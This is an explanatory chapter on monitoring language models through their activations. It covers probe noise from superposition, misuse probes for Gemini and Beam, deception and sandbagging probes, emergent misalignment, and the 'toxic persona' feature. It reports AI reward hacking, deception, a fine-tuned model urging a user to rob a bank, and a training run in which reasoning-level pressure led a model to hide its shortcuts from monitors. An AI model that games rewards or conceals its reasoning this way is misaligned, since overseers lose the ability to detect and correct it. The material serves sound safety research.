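### How overlapping features disturb a probe

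The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a bias. If the total is above a threshold, it raises an alarm. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers first used probes widely to study what information a layer's activations carry, such as a word's grammatical category or the length of a sentence.

Suppose the probe's weights match the direction φ of the feature it should detect. Leaving out the bias, its score is

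*s* + Σⱼ *x*ⱼ (φⱼ · φ),

where *s* is the strength of that feature and the sum runs over all the other active features. Each of them adds its own strength *x*ⱼ multiplied by its overlap with φ. Even a perfectly aimed probe therefore picks up a little of every other active feature.

For example, suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions. The target feature has a strength of 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. Every other active feature has a strength of 1 and a random direction. The overlap between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. Independent overlaps partly cancel, so *k* other active features produce noise with a standard deviation of √*k*/64.

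| Other active features | Standard deviation of the noise | False alarms on tokens without the target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 7 in 10,000 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5 in 100 |
| 900 | 0.47 | 14 in 100 |

The probe also fails to detect the target at the same rates, because the noise is as likely to lower a score of 1 below 0.5 as to raise a score of 0 above it.

The number of features the layer *stores* doesn't appear in this calculation, so under these assumptions a model could learn thousands of extra tasks without making the probe noisier, as long as no more features were active at once.

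This calculation assumes that the other features have equal strengths and independent random directions, and that the probe isn't adjusted to avoid them. Training a probe can reduce the interference. In the shop's superposed network, anger has the direction (0.8, −0.6) and a deadline has the direction (0.8, 0.6). A probe with the weights (0.6, −0.8) scores 0 for a deadline and 0.96 for anger, so it removes the leak while losing only 4 per cent of the anger signal. In the larger layer, if the same 400 features caused all the noise, a probe could be perpendicular to all of them and still keep about 95 per cent of the target's signal.

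Correlated features can cause many more false alarms. Suppose 100 features are active whenever the model reads computer code, and each overlaps with the target by 0.005. This is only a third of the typical random overlap, but these overlaps all have the same sign, so they add up to 0.5. About half of all harmless code tokens would then raise an alarm.

A low error rate per token can also add up to a high error rate over a whole text. If there are 7 false alarms per 10,000 tokens and the errors are independent, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens has about a 50% chance of raising at least one. Averaging the scores over the text would reduce the noise but also dilute a short harmful passage. Ten harmful tokens in a text of 1,000 would raise the average by only 0.01.

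### Misuse probes for Gemini and Beam

Google DeepMind's engineers faced this trade-off when they built monitors for Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of ordinary code. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same prompts from their text.

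| Monitor | Coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
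| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The first probe, which averaged over the whole text, missed almost every attack in a long prompt. The second took the highest value of a running average in which the newest token counts for half. It caught nearly all of these attacks but flagged far more harmless long prompts. The third passes the activations through a small network, takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens, and uses the highest one, which largely avoids both problems. Kramár and colleagues could also have trained on long prompts, but this was 22 times as expensive.

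The third probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. A more likely reason than random noise from superposition is that questions about defence and requests for attacks activate many of the same features. Some of the difficulty lies in the questions themselves, since Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged even more of them when it read the text.

Even a small false-alarm rate matters because attacks are rare. If a million coding prompts included 100 attacks, the third probe, at its measured rates, would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has used these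 findings to deploy misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini.

Newer probes can also show where in a long session the harm occurs. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one for Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens. The researchers divided each training session into requests, actions and explanations, and had a language model label each chunk as harmful or harmless.

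They chose an alarm threshold that flagged 5 per cent of harmless sessions in a separate dataset, then kept it fixed. On sessions from the same sources, the probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44 per cent of harmless sessions. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, it flagged 0.56 per cent. On single requests, it detected 78.7 per cent of the harmful ones and flagged 5.73 per cent of the harmless ones. The false-alarm rate therefore differed about tenfold between kinds of text.

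The figure of 93.1 per cent may be too high, because the labelling system left out chunks it couldn't classify as harmful or harmless, and these are probably the hardest to classify. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, detected 72.7 per cent of the harmful chunks by reading the text, but it had no training on these sessions. All three language models that Alfano and colleagues tested did better than the probe on single requests when few false alarms were allowed.

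Probes trained on chunk labels were better at locating harmful passages than probes trained on one label per session, but worse at identifying which sessions contained any. A good score for whole sessions is therefore weak evidence that a probe can distinguish a harmful request from the model's harmless refusal.

### Deception in unfamiliar settings

Deception is harder to test than misuse, because the same kind of text can be honest or deceptive depending on what the model knows. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a linear probe on role-playing scenarios in which an 8-billion-parameter model was either honest or deceptive. They then tested the probe on three other kinds of deception, two involving insider trading and one involving sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly at a task.

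AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging.

Yoo and Skapars tested whether the activations contained a usable signal, using only the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most. Within those directions, probes trained on examples of each new kind of deception scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the signal was present. The original probe had given too much weight to directions that distinguished honest from deceptive answers only in the role-playing data.

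To remove the misleading directions, the researchers asked a language model to describe each of the 100 directions and judge whether it would apply in other settings, without showing it the new tests. A probe that used the 19 highest-rated directions scored 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test, up from 0.706, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. In this model at least, the main difficulty was choosing the right direction, a different problem from the noise in the table of random features.

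Good transfer can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) tested a probe for lies in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After training on lies about geography, the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history. But the lies all followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template. A stricter test would change the form of the lie as well as its subject.

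### When harmful behaviours share a direction

In all these cases, sharing makes monitoring harder because harmless and harmful texts activate the same features. Sharing could help if many *harmful* behaviours used the same feature, since a monitor for that feature might then catch behaviours nobody had labelled.

The best evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do something harmful in one narrow subject makes it behave badly in others. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law and other subjects. One model trained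 to give bad advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a common cause of misalignment across models. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, Soligo's team calculated the average difference in activations between a model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to an ordinary model's activations made the model misaligned, and removing it from many misaligned models made them more aligned. The team also found directions for particular kinds of misalignment, so the common direction doesn't fully explain the misalignment.

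Turner and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced this effect with a very small change to a model. They used a single "rank-1 adapter", which adds the outer product of two vectors, *b* and *a*, to one weight matrix. For an input *x*, this changes the layer's output by (*a* · *x*)*b*, so the adapter shifts activations only along the direction *b*, by an amount that depends on how strongly *x* points along *a*.

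Models trained on different kinds of harmful advice may also use some of the same attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, one to give harmful medical advice, one to give risky financial advice and one to give dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how much the head moved activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five in all three copies.

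They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with that of the original model.

| Training | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These results suggest that the models rely on common parts, and they are stronger evidence of this than similar directions are. However, the test used only nine prompts, and the three models started from the same weights. Haseeb and Tahir also calculated all three directions from the medical model's answers, which may have made the models look more alike.

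### Why harmful training spreads

Training on bad medical advice could produce a model that gives bad advice only about medicine, or one that is misaligned more generally. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues compared these two solutions and found the general one much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability.

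The rank-1 adapter illustrates the point about efficiency. Suppose every question activates a common "question" feature at strength 1, and medical questions also activate a perpendicular "medicine" feature at strength 0.5. Training must make *a* · *x* equal 1 on medical questions.

| Solution | Weight on "question" | Weight on "medicine" | Length of *a* | Push on medical questions | Push on other questions |
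|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shortest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.8 |

The narrow solution needs a vector more than twice as long. If training starts with *a* at zero, holds *b* fixed and uses only medical questions, it reaches the shortest solution, which also pushes the model 80 per cent of the way towards harmful answers on every other subject. The training data contain no other subjects, so nothing penalises this. Real fine-tuning changes many more weights, but the example shows how a shared feature can spread a behaviour to subjects where training never rewarded it.

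Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice and tried to steer it towards a narrower solution by raising and lowering the learning rate on different schedules. None of the schedules made the model behave meaningfully better on other subjects at a similar training loss.

Stopping training earlier may work better. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models learned the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, and that stopping early usually avoided the misalignment while keeping more than 90 per cent of task performance. The study found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly among the largest, whereas Turner and colleagues produced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters. So how often it appears may depend heavily on the training data and on when training stops.

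A model could start relying on the general solution well before this shows in its answers to other questions. That could explain why the narrow task comes first even if the general solution is easier.

### The shared feature as an early warning

OpenAI's results suggest that activations can reveal misalignment early. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The most important, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

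They think the model learned to represent such characters from its original training text. Activating one lowers the loss during harmful fine-tuning by making a wrong answer about cars more likely, but it also makes the character's other behaviour more likely.

The increase in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. The feature's activation rose when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the models still scored zero on the test for misalignment. Visible misalignment appeared only at higher proportions, such as 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

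The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test too, but researchers found with more specific tests that it had become more deceptive. This is the clearest example here of how sharing can help a monitor, because researchers found the feature by studying one kind of bad training and it also became more active after another kind.

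The same sharing limits how the feature can be used, since a monitor that raised an alarm whenever it was active would presumably flag a user who asked for a villain's dialogue. The comparisons were also between whole models, with an earlier version as a reference, which is easier than judging a single answer. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI already knew what behaviour they were looking for, although the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 features whose activation rose most when they used only the fine-tuning data.

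A single feature also cannot show which kind of misbehaviour to expect. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. A minor bad habit, such as approving too many refunds, might not involve a villainous persona.

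### Training that hides the signs of a behaviour

A monitor can stop detecting a behaviour if training on another objective changes how that behaviour appears. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens to reward hacking when training acts directly on this written reasoning.

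According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent during training, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

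To see how this would affect a monitor, suppose the model takes 100 shortcuts at the start of training and 126 at the end.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone who only read the reasoning would see a small improvement, even though the number of hidden shortcuts had quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less, though the original run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

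The shop could cause a similar problem by penalising its model for writing "the customer is angry, so I'll approve this" before a forbidden refund. The model might stop writing the sentence but keep approving the refunds. A probe that reads anger from the activations might still work, because the penalty applies only to the words. But training the model to drop the words would also change weights that shape the activations, so the shop would have to retest the probe. Alfano and colleagues also leave open how well a probe would keep working if developers used its scores in training.

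### Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only the property its makers chose to label. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text, using tools called natural language autoencoders. The company reports that describing a model's inner workings in plain language makes unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. In principle, someone reading the translation could notice a behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. However, a short translation can't cover hundreds of active features, so it may leave out a weak one that matters.
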